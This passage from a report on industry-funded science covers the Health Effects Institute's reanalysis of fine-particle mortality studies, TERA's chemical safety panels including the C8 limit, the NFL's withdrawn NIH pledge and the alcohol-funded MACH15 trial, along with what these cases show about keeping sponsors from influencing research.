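| The same, with new measures of job hazards | 1.15 (1.07–1.24) |
| The same, with exercise | 1.13 (no interval given) |
| The same, with change in the city's population | 1.07 (0.99–1.17) |
| The same, with sulfur dioxide | 1.03 (0.95–1.13) |
| Allowing for random differences between cities | 1.29 (1.12–1.48) |
| Allowing for differences between regions as well | 1.16 (0.99–1.37) |
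| Regional model with sulfur dioxide | 1.11 (0.93–1.33) |

Sulfur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, was the most serious complication. When the team adjusted for it, the link between fine particles and deaths from all causes shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The link between sulfur dioxide and deaths persisted after the team adjusted for particles. If the gas did much of the harm, regulating particles would save fewer lives. But the effects of the two pollutants are hard to separate because their levels tend to rise and fall together. Only 38 of the 50 cities had sulfur dioxide data. The institute's review panel also warned that the regional adjustments might remove too much of the effect of particles, which spread over wide areas, and too little of the effect of sulfur dioxide, which varies more locally.

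The new analysis also found that the risk varied with education. In the Cancer Society study, the relative risk was 1.35 for people who had not finished high school and 1.06 for those who had studied beyond it, a difference nobody could explain. The original researchers pointed out that their study might have understated the danger to the whole population, because the Cancer Society's volunteers had recruited mostly well-educated people. In the Six Cities data, using pollution levels that changed from year to year instead of one long-term average reduced the relative risk from 1.31 to 1.16.

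In its commentary, the review panel wrote that six data points were too few to justify the kind of regression the Six Cities study used. It also noted that the models left some of the variation in death rates between cities unexplained. If a single unknown factor accounted for all of that unexplained variation, which the panel thought unlikely, its relative risk would be between 1.27 and 1.47, as large as the effect of pollution.

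The institute concluded that the reanalysis had not substantively changed the original finding of an association between particles and deaths. That is a fair summary of the tests as a whole, although the sulfur dioxide results alone gave the original studies less support. The institute also said that more than one pollutant might be responsible and that no single study of this kind could prove causation.

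The original researchers welcomed most of the work but thought the testing had gone too far. They argued that if enough combinations of variables were tried, some would weaken the result by chance, and that at times the project seemed an attempt "to bludgeon the data until they succumbed". The objection has some merit, though the panel had outlined the main types of tests in advance and invited public comment on the plan.

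### Who stayed unconvinced

Newspapers reported the result as a vindication. A week later, the Fox News column *The EPA's Secret Science* argued that anyone who used essentially the same method would get the same answer. That is a reasonable point about the replication, but it ignores most of the second half of the project. The column also objected that the analysts had left out the effects of diet and genetics, and said that allowing for exercise cut the risk by almost 30 percent. The institute's figures support the exercise claim, since the excess risk in the Cancer Society study fell from 18 to 13 percent, although the column doubted the quality of the exercise data.

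Taking part in the reanalysis did not persuade the critics. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule 2012) describes further objections that Moolgavkar, a member of the expert panel, published in 2005 and 2007. He argued that the standard model might not control properly for other risks, that the effect might not be linear, and that there were few observations at the low pollution levels now common. In 2010, ten years after the reanalysis, Arnett still called the association weak.

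Pope, Burnett, Krewski and colleagues published a further study of the Cancer Society group in 2002. Members of the reanalysis team were now working with the researchers whose studies they had checked, so their joint work was no longer an outside test. In 2009 the institute published an extended analysis that again found a risk from particles and suggested that the effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

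Enstrom (2018), however, reported in a comment to the EPA that his 2017 reanalysis of the Cancer Society group had found no robust relationship between fine particles and deaths. This suggests that wider access to data would not necessarily have ended the dispute either, because analysts with the same records can choose different cities, years and models.

Industry groups also fought the standard in court. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets air quality standards. The following year a federal appeals court upheld the fine particle standard and rejected the argument that the EPA had to obtain and publish the data behind the studies. Little of this outcome can be credited to the reanalysis, because the courts were reviewing a decision that the EPA had made three years before the reanalysis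 appeared.

### The fight over "secret science"

Congress had meanwhile tried to require that more data be made public. A 1998 law, the Shelby Amendment, let the public request data from some federally funded research, but the rules that put it into effect protected private medical information. In 2014, 2015 and 2017 the House passed bills to stop the EPA from relying on studies whose data were not public, but none passed the Senate.

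The EPA then tried to do something similar by regulation. Its *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), which critics and supporters alike called the "secret science" rule, covered dose-response data, which show how harm changes with exposure. The agency would give preference to studies whose underlying data were available (Williams, *EPA Finalizes Much-Criticized "Transparency" Rule*). Supporters said the public should be able to see the evidence behind costly regulations. Opponents said the rule would push aside sound medical research because of privacy promises that scientists could not break. The institute's reanalysis had shown that studies could be checked independently without releasing their data to the public, so regulators did not have to choose between open data and unchecked studies.

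The rule lasted less than four weeks. The EPA had issued it under a law that lets departments manage their own internal affairs, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Non-GHG Emission Standards with GHG Co-Benefits*. A federal judge in Montana found that the rule went beyond internal procedure and struck it down on February 1, 2021, after the new administration asked the court to do so. The ruling therefore concerned the EPA's legal authority and did not settle whether the agency should use undisclosed data.

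The issue returned in May 2025, when President Trump signed a government-wide order on "gold standard science". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that the order requires agencies to make models and analyses public and gives political appointees oversight of scientific research. The tracker compares the order with the 2021 rule, as does Frey (2025) in *How Trump's 'gold standard' politicizes federal science*. Frey ran the EPA's research office under President Biden, so he is not a neutral observer. The order allows for policies that protect sensitive personal information, which leaves agencies some room to keep using confidential health studies.

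How the EPA will use that discretion is still unclear. The agency's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) treats the order as the basis for its scientific work, and *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), from August, cites the order in explaining how the agency will judge the dangers of chemicals. The EPA's page on the 2021 rule, last updated in May 2026, still listed the court order that struck down the rule. An administration that wanted to discount the Six Cities study could now cite a presidential order, and the institute's audit of the data 26 years earlier would not necessarily protect the study.

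### What the check cost

The reanalysis cost $899,046, about 15 percent of what the institute received from its two sponsors in a typical year at the time. It took 39 months from Harvard's request to publication in July 2000. Appointing the panel, choosing the team, negotiating access and planning took the first 15 months, and the analysis formally began in July 1998. Analysis, review and publication took the other two years.

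For that price, the institute examined confidential records for people who did not trust each other, found real errors, and published results that helped and hurt both sides. It could not satisfy people who wanted to run their own tests, because the agreement gave almost no one outside Krewski's team access to the records. The original researchers left it to society to judge whether the work was worth the money, and thought such projects should be reserved for unusually serious disputes.

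The delay did less damage than it might have, because the EPA did not finish its next review of the particle standard until 2006. Developers may replace AI models within months, so an institute checking confidential evidence about them would have to appoint its panel and agree on terms of access before a dispute began. That could save much of the first 15 months, but the analysis and review would still take time.

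## Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment: money from both sides without separation

Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment (TERA) is a nonprofit in Cincinnati that estimates how much of a chemical people can safely take in. Like the Health Effects Institute, it has taken money from both industry and government for decades. But TERA's clients pay for particular jobs, often on chemicals they make or regulate, whereas the institute's sponsors pay for a whole program and stay out of the studies. Environmental groups and some academics came to distrust TERA, although less than half of its work came from industry in almost every year.

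Michael Dourson, a toxicologist, founded TERA in 1995 after 15 years at the EPA, where he had helped create the agency's database of chemical hazards. The EPA worked slowly, and by 2014 it had evaluated 558 of the 84,000 chemicals on the market, according to *One-stop science shop has become a favorite of industry—and Texas* (2014), an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity and InsideClimate News. Dourson wanted to move faster and to bring together scientists from government, universities and industry. EPA conflict-of-interest rules kept the agency's scientists from taking money to attend industry events. He thought this hindered good science, so he made TERA a nonprofit that could host such meetings itself.

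### Who paid

TERA's *Annual Funding Sources* divides the organization's work into "government and other nonprofit" and "industry and industry related". This table gives the industry share. The last figure, from TERA's *2024 Numbers*, is the share from for-profit sponsors.

| Years | Industry share in each year, in order (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 33, 62, 47, 39, 34 |
| 2000–2004 | 42, 53, 28, 21, 18 |
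| 2005–2009 | 18, 27, 28, 33, 31 |
| 2010–2014 | 34, 33, 40, 37, 43 |
| 2015–2019 | 32, 0, 0, 45, 43 |
| 2020–2024 | 43, 40, 48, 28, 32 |

The average is about a third, and industry work exceeded half only in 1996 and 2001. TERA has cited this record against its critics.

TERA's funding categories are imprecise. *Cozying Up* (Steinzor and Radin, 2012), written for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, put TERA's 2010 revenue at about $2.4 million, with 32 percent coming directly from industry, about 40 percent from government and about 30 percent from nonprofits. One of the nonprofits was the Aerospace Industries Association, which paid for a panel on whether hexavalent chromium causes cancer. Boeing and Alcoa, which use the metal heavily, help fund the association. Some of the government money came from the Defense Department, which could owe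 millions of dollars over its own use of toxic chemicals. In 2024 the larger sponsors on TERA's nonprofit list included its own workshops, training courses and internal research, but no government agency.

The discipline Guston had in mind requires two opposed sponsors who depend on the same piece of work, so even an exactly equal split in TERA's funding would not have created it. Canada's health agency, which paid TERA to review some chemicals, had little reason to check what TERA concluded about a different chemical for Dow.

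### Client, author and reviewer

In 2011 Burger King, Frito-Lay and other food companies paid for a study of acrylamide, a possible carcinogen in french fries and potato chips. Four of its eight authors worked at TERA, and Dourson was the lead author. TERA then chose the panel that reviewed the study. The result was ten times less protective than the EPA's cancer risk value. It went into TERA's own database, with the funders named in footnotes.

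Peer review panels brought in about a third of TERA's business. TERA picked the experts, screened them for conflicts and ran the meetings. The Center for Public Integrity and InsideClimate News examined 68 panels and workshops and found that most had a fairly balanced mix of panelists' employers. But industry had funded more than half of the studies under review, and only a few of the 240 panelists came from environmental groups. Dourson sat on 69 percent of the panels, usually as chair. Ruthann Rudel, of a breast cancer research center, served on nine and sometimes felt like the only person there to speak for environmental health. She also thought her contributions had changed the outcomes, so the panels were probably more than a formality.

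A company could pay to have its proposed safe dose reviewed for the database, and if the study passed, TERA listed the dose next to the government values. Industry groups were the clients for half of the 28 panels of this kind. Dourson called the database a public service because people would not otherwise see the companies' values.

Some clients were in a dispute with a regulator when they hired TERA. In 2009 Monsanto and Dow paid for a panel on the breakdown products of two of their herbicides, which Wisconsin and Minnesota had begun to limit in water. Five of the nine panelists were TERA employees. Wisconsin had relied on a Monsanto study in which animals received the chemical in their drinking water. The panel set that study aside because the animals might have disliked the taste and become dehydrated. The objection is plausible, but the panel then relied on feeding studies that industry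 had also sponsored. By Steinzor and Radin's conversion, the panel's recommended dose for one breakdown product would allow 5,600 parts per billion in drinking water, compared with Wisconsin's limit of 20.

Texas's environmental agency also gave TERA a $600,000 contract to help review the agency's own chemical evaluations. Michael Honeycutt, who ran the agency's toxicology division and was a close friend of Dourson, sat on the steering committee of a TERA affiliate, although the agency said he stepped aside when it proposed a project. TERA endorsed Texas values for arsenic and hexavalent chromium that were much looser than those of California or the EPA, and Texas cited the review as scientific approval.

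### How a panel arrived at 150 parts per billion

TERA's best-documented assessment concerns C8, also called PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. State officials learned in 2000 that C8, which no regulation covered, was in the drinking water of nearby Lubeck. In November 2001 DuPont signed a consent order (a binding settlement) with two state agencies. The company agreed to obey whatever limits a team of toxicologists derived, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Ammonium Perfluorooctanoate (C8) Assessment of Toxicity Team (CATT) Report* (2002).

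The state hired a nonprofit contractor, which hired TERA, so TERA has correctly denied that DuPont hired it. But the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Public Meeting Regarding C8* (2002), a set of slides for residents, lists a $250,000 reimbursement from DuPont to the state for the team's work. TERA probably counted the job as government work, even though the company under investigation was paying for at least part of it.

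DuPont also favored TERA. The Intercept's *Trump's EPA Chemical Safety Nominee Was in the Business of Blessing Pollution* (2017) quotes an internal email in which a DuPont employee reported that TERA was colleagues' leading choice to review PFOA. The employee added that TERA could put a package together and "sell this to EPA, or whomever we desired". The email is evidence of what DuPont expected from TERA, but it doesn't show what TERA did.

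The panel had ten voting members. Three came from TERA, three from the EPA, one from another federal health agency and one from the state, whose toxicologist, Dee Ann Staats, chaired the panel. The other two were a DuPont employee and a DuPont consultant. They met for about 18 hours over two days in May 2002. The meeting was closed to the public because it was part of an enforcement action. TERA took the minutes, which leave out who said what and how each person voted.

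TERA had also sorted the evidence beforehand and picked out the studies that could support a limit. It drafted safety factors but sensibly kept them from most of the panel until the meeting to avoid influencing anyone. The DuPont employee, Gerald Kennedy, was the lead author of the study behind the limit for air, and the panel asked him to supply the study's missing data.

For drinking water, the panel started from a study of two generations of rats. The male rats' livers and kidneys had grown heavier at the lowest dose tested, so the panel used a statistical model to estimate a lower dose at which little harm would occur. This was 0.42 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The panel divided it by 10 because people might be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

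0.42 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.0042, rounded to 0.004 milligrams per kilogram per day.

An adult weighing 70 kilograms could therefore take in 0.28 milligrams a day. If that person drinks two liters of water a day, the limit is 0.14 milligrams per liter. Assuming 350 days of exposure a year instead of 365 raises the limit to 0.146, or 146 ppb, which the panel rounded to 150.

Choosing another study would have made little difference, since all the candidates gave safe doses between 0.003 and 0.01. The first factor of 10 looks weaker. The panelists knew that rats clear half a dose of C8 in 5 to 7 days, while people seemed to take more than a year. If the chemical otherwise behaves the same way, an equal daily dose would build up to over 50 times as much in a person as in a rat. The panel kept the standard factor because it considered the human data too limited to justify another. The calculation also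 made no allowance for C8 from sources other than water. The Environmental Working Group (EWG), an advocacy group, objected that counting other sources and protecting infants would have given a limit 15 to 100 times lower.

Here is how the panel's number compares with others for C8 in drinking water. The later ones come from EWG's *A Sticky History*.

| Origin of the value | ppb |
|---|---|
| DuPont's internal guideline, early 1990s | 1 or 3 |
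| Draft by a consulting firm working for DuPont, November 2001 | 210 |
| Interim level in an EPA order, March 2002 | 14 |
| West Virginia panel, May 2002 | 150 |
| New Jersey guidance, 2007 | 0.04 |
| EPA short-term advisory, 2009 | 0.4 |
| EPA advisory for C8 and a related chemical, 2016 | 0.07 |

The EPA order required DuPont to provide other water to anyone whose drinking water exceeded the interim level, and the panel's level of 150 ppb replaced the interim one. None of the drinking water that officials had tested exceeded 150 ppb. The Division of Water and Waste Management's *Final C-8 GIST Report* gives 23.6 ppb as the highest level in a private water source in Ohio. A household drinking that water would have qualified for replacement water under the interim level but not under the new one. Public supplies in West Virginia were all below 2 ppb, so they met both levels. The state used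 the 150 ppb level until 2006, according to The Intercept.

The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection defended the gap between the new limit and DuPont's own guideline, which rested on a single two-week inhalation study. The department told residents it had a "high degree of confidence" that the underlying safe dose would not change much. The EPA's 2016 advisory level was about 2,000 times lower than the panel's limit.

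Later regulators had more evidence, so this gap doesn't show that anyone on the panel acted in bad faith. Half of the voting members worked for government, and the decisions on the safe dose were unanimous, with one EPA scientist abstaining. But the meeting was closed and the minutes named nobody, so outsiders could not check whether TERA's preparation or DuPont's two members had swayed the rest of the panel.

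DuPont later settled a lawsuit by paying for a large study of residents' health and for a science panel that a West Virginia court approved. In *C8 Health Project Design Methods and Participants* (2021), the panel's researchers declared that they had been free to design, interpret and publish their work independently of the court and both parties. DuPont's funding did not prevent them from linking C8 to kidney and testicular cancer. A jury relied on that finding when it awarded $1.6 million to an Ohio woman with kidney cancer, and in 2017 DuPont and its spinoff Chemours settled more than 3,500 claims for $671 million, according to EWG's *EPA Chemical Safety Nominee Aided DuPont Teflon Scandal*. The science panel had human data that the 2002 panel lacked, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of their designs.

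### What Dourson said in reply

Steinzor and Radin urged government scientists to withdraw from TERA's activities at once, because their presence lent credibility to work that served industry. The Center for Public Integrity, a newsroom, based its criticism on its own count of the panels. But it also quoted Steinzor, who accused TERA of "whitewashing the work of industry", so the two critiques are not entirely independent.

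Dourson told the center that "we get criticized by everyone" and that TERA's range of clients showed it was neutral. He said that anyone with a financial conflict was kept off a panel, but that bias was different and unavoidable. Asked about TERA's work in the 1990s for a tobacco-funded research center, he replied that "Jesus hung out with prostitutes and tax collectors". He said he later stopped working for the industry because it should not be selling cigarettes.

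His strongest evidence came from another West Virginia case. In 2014 a coal-processing chemical made by Eastman leaked into a river that supplied water to 300,000 people, and a state contractor hired TERA to review the federal safety level. Its panel, which Dourson chaired, recommended a short-term level eight times stricter. Dourson had worked for Eastman, but TERA's conflict report for the panel did not mention it. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also sided with TERA, telling a public commenter that it considered TERA independent.

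### The nomination and after

In July 2017 President Trump nominated Dourson to run the EPA's chemical safety office, which would have put him in charge of regulating many former clients. Senators questioned him in October about C8. Denison (2017), a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), called his answers incomplete and misleading. EDF later reported that Dourson had told an official of the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, about the appointment nearly two months before the announcement. A Senate committee advanced the nomination, but he withdrew in December amid opposition from both parties.

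TERA joined the University of Cincinnati in 2015. By its own figures, it did no industry work in 2016 or 2017, but the industry share was back at 45 percent in 2018. By 2021 TERA was an independent nonprofit again and was hosting an effort to agree on a safe dose for PFOA, with Dourson and Honeycutt among the contacts. In 2024 Dourson proposed new research to challenge a federal limit on PFOA and related chemicals in drinking water. Penny Fenner-Crisp, a former EPA manager who had worked with him, said it was "unusual to be so blatant", as reported in AOL's *Scientists tied to chemical industry plan to derail PFAS rule on drinking water*. TERA still operates, and the American Chemistry Council was among its larger sponsors in 2024.

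### The safeguards TERA lacked

TERA published its income by source, screened panelists for conflicts and told sponsors that they could not dictate its conclusions. TERA's *Our Mission & History* describes independence as a matter of staff training, open-mindedness and care in choosing projects. Much of this depends on the good judgment of people who also need to win more contracts.

TERA had no common fund, so a company could choose which chemical to have assessed and when, as Monsanto and Dow did, and pay for that assessment alone. No rule stopped TERA from choosing the reviewers for its own staff's studies. Dourson had a permanent seat on the board, and unlike the Health Effects Institute's sponsors, TERA's could not veto a new director. Disclosure was also unreliable, as the acrylamide footnotes and the missing Eastman work show.

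For C8, West Virginia shares the blame, because the state's agreement with DuPont named the panelists. The agreement gave votes to two people DuPont paid, and no separate committee was assigned to publish a critique of the result. Residents were given a number and promised high confidence in it, but they got no independent account of how weak the extrapolation from rats to people was.

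## Football and alcohol money at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, can take private money through a separate nonprofit, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. A company gives to the foundation, the foundation passes the money on, and NIH chooses the scientists. This arrangement failed twice in the 2010s, although it looks like the safeguard TERA needed. The National Football League (NFL) withdrew its money from a brain injury study after learning who would lead it. Then five alcohol companies agreed to pay for most of a clinical trial. NIH officials had been discussing the trial's design with the industry before any money was committed.

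### The league's pledge

In 2012 the NFL pledged $30 million to the foundation for research on medical conditions in athletes. NIH later decided to use part of it for a $16 million study of football and brain disease under Robert Stern of Boston University, who had criticized the league. Sources told ESPN's *Outside the Lines* in December 2015 that the league had balked at paying for it because of Stern. Four Democrats in Congress then asked whether the league held a veto over NIH's choice of projects (Office of Rep. DeGette, 2016).

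In May 2016, Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee alleged in a report that the National Football League had pressed NIH to move a brain disease study to researchers the league preferred. They also alleged that when NIH refused, the league backed out and taxpayers bore the cost, according to The Week's *Congressional report alleges NFL meddled with government brain disease study*. The league withdrew almost all its funding for the study, and NIH had to find the money in its own budget.

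The complaint against Stern was that he was biased. NIH investigated and found no evidence of bias or a conflict of interest, and the House staff agreed. The staff did see a conflict on the league's side, where one of the NFL's medical advisers had applied for the same grant, lost, and then become a leading critic of the award to Stern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the NFL tried to manipulate a government study* (2016).

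The league said it "categorically" rejected any suggestion of improper influence and had raised its concerns "through the appropriate channels". It had earlier called the ESPN story inaccurate and said that NIH controlled all funding decisions. The staff report was also the work of one party. *House Energy and Commerce Leaders Ask HHS IG to Investigate NFL-NIH Research* (2016), a bulletin from the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports that in September 2016 four Republicans on the same committee questioned it and asked the health department's inspector general to investigate. But the league accepts in its own defense that it objected to the award, so the dispute is over whether the objection was improper.

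### How a pledge becomes a veto

The league's statement that NIH controlled all funding decisions may well have been true, because NIH chose who would do the study. But the league could still decide whether to pay for it.

Suppose a panel ranks three research teams, and the sponsor fears the one at the top. If the sponsor has already paid, it can do little but complain. If it has only promised the money, it can wait for the ranking and agree to fund the second or third team but not the first, without ever naming a team it wants. The agency must then drop its first choice, cancel the study or find $16 million elsewhere. NIH could afford to replace the money, so the study went ahead. A small institute with no other income could not have done so, and its panel would know that when it ranked the teams, so the threat could influence the ranking even if the sponsor said nothing.

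A rule against sponsors taking part in selection doesn't solve this problem, and the NFL agreement apparently had one. When he released the staff report, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the research agreement clearly barred the league from weighing in on the choice of grantees. The rule that would have worked requires the sponsor to pay the full sum, or at least the full cost of a study, before the agency invites applications, and bars it from taking the money back because of who wins. If the agreement contained such a rule, NIH failed to enforce it. At the Health Effects Institute, which also keeps sponsors out of selection, a carmaker could punish a research team it disliked only by ending its funding for the whole program.

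Some sponsors will give less, or nothing, if they have to pay in advance and can't see what they are paying for. They may also have a legitimate complaint about an investigator and need somewhere to take it. NIH's inquiry into Stern suggests a process in which anyone may allege a conflict, the agency decides, and the money stays where it is in the meantime.

The partnership ended in 2017 with roughly half of the $30 million unspent.

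### A trial of one drink a day

The alcohol trial began with a real scientific question, whether moderate drinking protects against heart disease. Many observational studies have found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among abstainers. Researchers call this pattern the J curve because risk falls with light drinking and rises with heavier drinking. But abstainers may differ from moderate drinkers in other ways, and some stopped drinking because they were ill. Studies that correct for this, or that use inherited genetic differences as a stand-in for drinking habits, find a smaller benefit or none. Randomly assigning people to drink or abstain would avoid most of these problems, but nobody had done it on a large scale for long enough to count heart attacks.

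*Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Mukamal, 2017) is the protocol for a trial led by Kenneth Mukamal of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. He planned to enroll about 7,800 people aged 50 or over with an above-average risk of heart disease, at 16 to 20 sites around the world. Half would have one alcoholic drink a day, of whatever kind they liked, and half would drink no alcohol. They would continue for six years on average, and the whole project would take ten.

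The usual estimate of the trial's cost was $100 million. The government's share was to come from the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), part of NIH. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following 'significant process irregularities'* (2018) puts that share at $20 million and the private share at $67.7 million. The private money was about two-thirds of the usual estimate, or 77 percent of the two commitments combined. The donors were Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard.

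Enrollment in the trial started in February 2018. In March, *The New York Times* reported on how officials had raised the money. NIH suspended the trial in May, and NIH director Francis Collins ended it in June, a few days after Anheuser-Busch InBev pulled out. By then the trial had enrolled 105 people and spent $11.8 million of the private gifts, according to NIH figures in Healio (2018), a medical news site. NIAAA had spent another $4 million.

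### How the agency courted the companies

Collins had asked a working group of his advisory committee to review the trial. It found that, from 2013, NIAAA staff had been in "early and frequent" contact with alcohol companies, apparently to persuade them to pay for it (PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018)). The group published many of the emails. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge used them to work out what the companies had wanted, in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health (MACH) Trial*. These public health researchers at the University of York are openly critical of the industry, but they give page numbers for the emails they quote, so readers can check them.

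In that account, two researchers initiated contact with Diageo in 2013. Spirits trade associations joined in, and then an industry-backed policy center collected questions from the large producers and put them to the officials and researchers. The contacts included conference calls, presentations, drinks and meals. From the start, the executives wanted to be sure that NIAAA would have a central role, because that would make other scientists more likely to accept the findings.

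The officials pitched the trial to executives by saying it could supply the level of evidence needed "if alcohol is to be recommended as part of a healthy diet", according to The BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry "bias"* (2018). One of the researchers wrote that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe". The New York Times found that NIAAA staff had at first planned to call the trial "Cheers". The name was a joke, but together with the other emails it suggests that people at the agency had a result in mind.

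The companies' questions covered nearly every part of the design, including the sample size, the safety monitoring, the choice of countries and how the researchers would communicate bad results. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and executives "co-produced" a biased trial. The evidence for that is mixed. The executives asked whether breast cancer would be a secondary outcome and whether the trial would exclude women with a family history of it. The final protocol did not include breast cancer as a secondary outcome, and it excluded women whose mother or sister had been treated for it. But there were also medical reasons for the exclusion. One executive suggested narrowing the age range to get a "tighter cohort", but the investigators evidently did not take the advice, since the protocol has no upper age limit and being 75 was enough to count as high risk. The companies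 may not have needed to win many of these arguments, because the officials and researchers already expected the same result as the companies.

Access was also useful to the industry for matters other than the trial. Executives used the same contacts to bring up the national dietary guidelines, and one complained more than once to an NIAAA employee about a grant for research on how privatizing liquor sales affects drinking.

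The agency also favored the researchers who would run the trial. NIH (2018) reports that two or three scientists who eventually led the trial had extensive input into the announcement of the funding they would then apply for. NIAAA never presented the announcement at an open meeting of its advisory council. The working group concluded that staff had in effect steered the money to an investigator they had chosen beforehand.

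Guston's theory depends on mutual distrust, which was missing in the alcohol trial. NIAAA and the companies both wanted the trial to happen, hoped for the same answer, and had invested in the same researchers. In the football case, NIH could refuse the sponsor because it could pay for the study itself. NIAAA had left itself without that option, since its officials accepted that the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money.

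### What the trial could and could not have found

The scientific objection was that the trial, as designed, would probably have detected any benefit to the heart and missed most of the harms, even if the investigators ran it honestly. Nobody accused them of falsifying anything, and the trial ended before it produced results.

The primary outcome was the first of five events: a nonfatal heart attack, a nonfatal stroke caused by a blockage, a hospital stay for angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart), a procedure to reopen a blocked artery, or death from any cause. Mukamal expected 2.6 percent of the abstainers to have one of these each year. He wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction of 18 percent among the drinkers. Ignoring dropouts, the 3,900 abstainers would have about

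3,900 × 6 × 0.026 = 608 events

in six years. With 18 percent fewer, the drinkers would have 499. Chance alone would typically make two such groups differ by about 33 (the square root of the total number of events), so a gap of 109 would stand out clearly.

Breast cancer is different. The protocol puts the increase in risk from one drink a day at about 10 percent. Half the participants were to be women, or 1,950 in each group. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 in every 1,000 women of this age develop breast cancer each year. The abstainers would then have about

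1,950 × 6 × 0.004 = 47 cases,

and the drinkers about five more. But chance would typically produce a gap of about 10. Even if alcohol caused all the extra cases, the trial would most likely report no significant difference. To have the same 80 percent chance of detecting this harm, it would need roughly 35 times as many women.

Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the extra cancers appear at once. Alcohol raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, within weeks, and this is the main way researchers think it might protect the heart. Cancers usually take much longer to develop. A six-year trial would therefore capture most of the supposed benefit but only the beginning of the harm. Reviewers whom NIH consulted in 2018 also said that the trial had too few patients and too little follow-up to assess cancer meaningfully.

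The primary outcome also left out some possible nonfatal harms of drinking. According to the protocol's summary of earlier research, light and moderate drinkers seem to have fewer strokes from blockages, but strokes from bleeding become more common as people drink more. The primary outcome included strokes from blockages but counted strokes from bleeding only if the person died. NIH's reviewers noted that it also left out heart failure unless it was fatal. The investigators would have recorded bleeding strokes, heart failure, cancers, falls and road accidents as adverse events for a safety board to monitor, but the trial was not designed to reach a conclusion about them.

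The rules for stopping early also treated benefits and harms differently. The protocol suggested ending the trial if the benefits for both heart disease and diabetes were strong enough that chance would produce each less than once in a thousand times, and if the other heart results agreed. It gave no numerical threshold for harms, but the board would consider stopping if rates among the drinkers looked "unacceptably elevated". Leaving this to the board's judgment may be reasonable, since a board can act before a harm reaches a fixed statistical threshold. But stopping early for benefit would have left even less time for cancers to appear.

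There are reasonable arguments for most of these choices. Trials often combine several common events into one outcome because studying rare ones would require an enormous number of people. Investigators choose high-risk patients for the same reason. It would be hard to justify telling a woman who has had breast cancer to drink every day. The primary outcome included all deaths, so fatal cancers and accidents would have counted against alcohol, and the statistical test would have detected a rise in heart disease as readily as a fall. The researchers have stood by their scientific decisions.

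Together, these choices meant that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms", in the working group's words. The participants had the most to gain from any benefit to the heart, and the investigators had screened out heavy drinkers, people with a history of alcohol abuse, and many of those at higher risk of breast cancer. Yet in the protocol, the investigators expected the results to apply to a wide variety of people at lower risk, and looked forward to "the first fully evidence-based guidelines" on drinking. For a healthy woman of 55, a small reduction in an already low risk of heart attack might not outweigh the added risk of breast cancer. The trial could have provided some evidence about her heart attack risk, but very little about her cancer risk.

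### The rules that existed

Federal health agencies may accept money from industry, but they may not solicit it directly or coordinate with the donor on the design of the research, according to Undark's *A Major Industry-Funded Alcohol Study Was Compromised* (2018). The rule against soliciting money would have prevented the alcohol affair if staff had followed it. The Hospitalist reports that NIH's management office found that a small number of NIAAA employees had broken the policy on soliciting gifts and bypassed standard procedures.

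By the time Mukamal's team wrote down another rule, which looked even stronger, the companies had already asked their questions and decided to pay. The protocol, dated June 2017, stated that private funders would have no role in any aspect of the trial's conduct, including its design, and that all their money would pass through the foundation. The emails between officials, researchers and executives run from June 2013 to February 2015.

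An intermediary that handles only money can't stop companies from exerting influence through direct contact. In *The disinformation playbook*, Reed, Hendlin and colleagues (2021) recommend third parties that collect industry funds and pass them to vetted researchers. That would stop a company from paying its own tester, and it is probably better than direct payment. But the foundation did roughly this for the alcohol trial, and the companies still had influence because they had been talking for months to the people the foundation was supposed to separate them from.

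The foundation did not know about these contacts, so it could not object to them. Senior NIAAA staff seem to have deliberately hidden them from the foundation and from some of their own colleagues. In February 2014 a wine industry blog reported that the foundation was looking for industry money for a large alcohol study. According to MDedge, one senior official had to ask another what it was about. In emails, officials discussed how to manage the leak. Later, the public registry of clinical trials and the title page of the protocol named only NIAAA as the sponsor, although the foundation's website listed the five companies. The story came out because a reporter used freedom of information requests to get emails and travel records.

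In December 2018 NIH said it would change its procedures. It would discuss plans for funding announcements in open session and give outside scientists no direct role in writing them. Where practical, the public could watch online the workshops that shape an announcement, and NIH would otherwise at least keep a public record of them. Staff would have to describe their earlier contacts with possible donors before the foundation took on a partnership. NIH would also keep a central list of partnerships that one of its institutes had declined for reasons such as reputation, so that a company could not simply try another institute.

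The open sessions are the most useful of these changes, because they give people outside the deal a chance to see it early. The form about earlier contacts is weaker, since it relies on staff to disclose contacts they might want to hide. NIH also declared that it must make the final decisions on trial design and analysis, but that would not have helped in 2013, when officials wanted what the companies wanted. None of these measures makes a pledge binding, so they would not stop a sponsor from doing what the NFL did.

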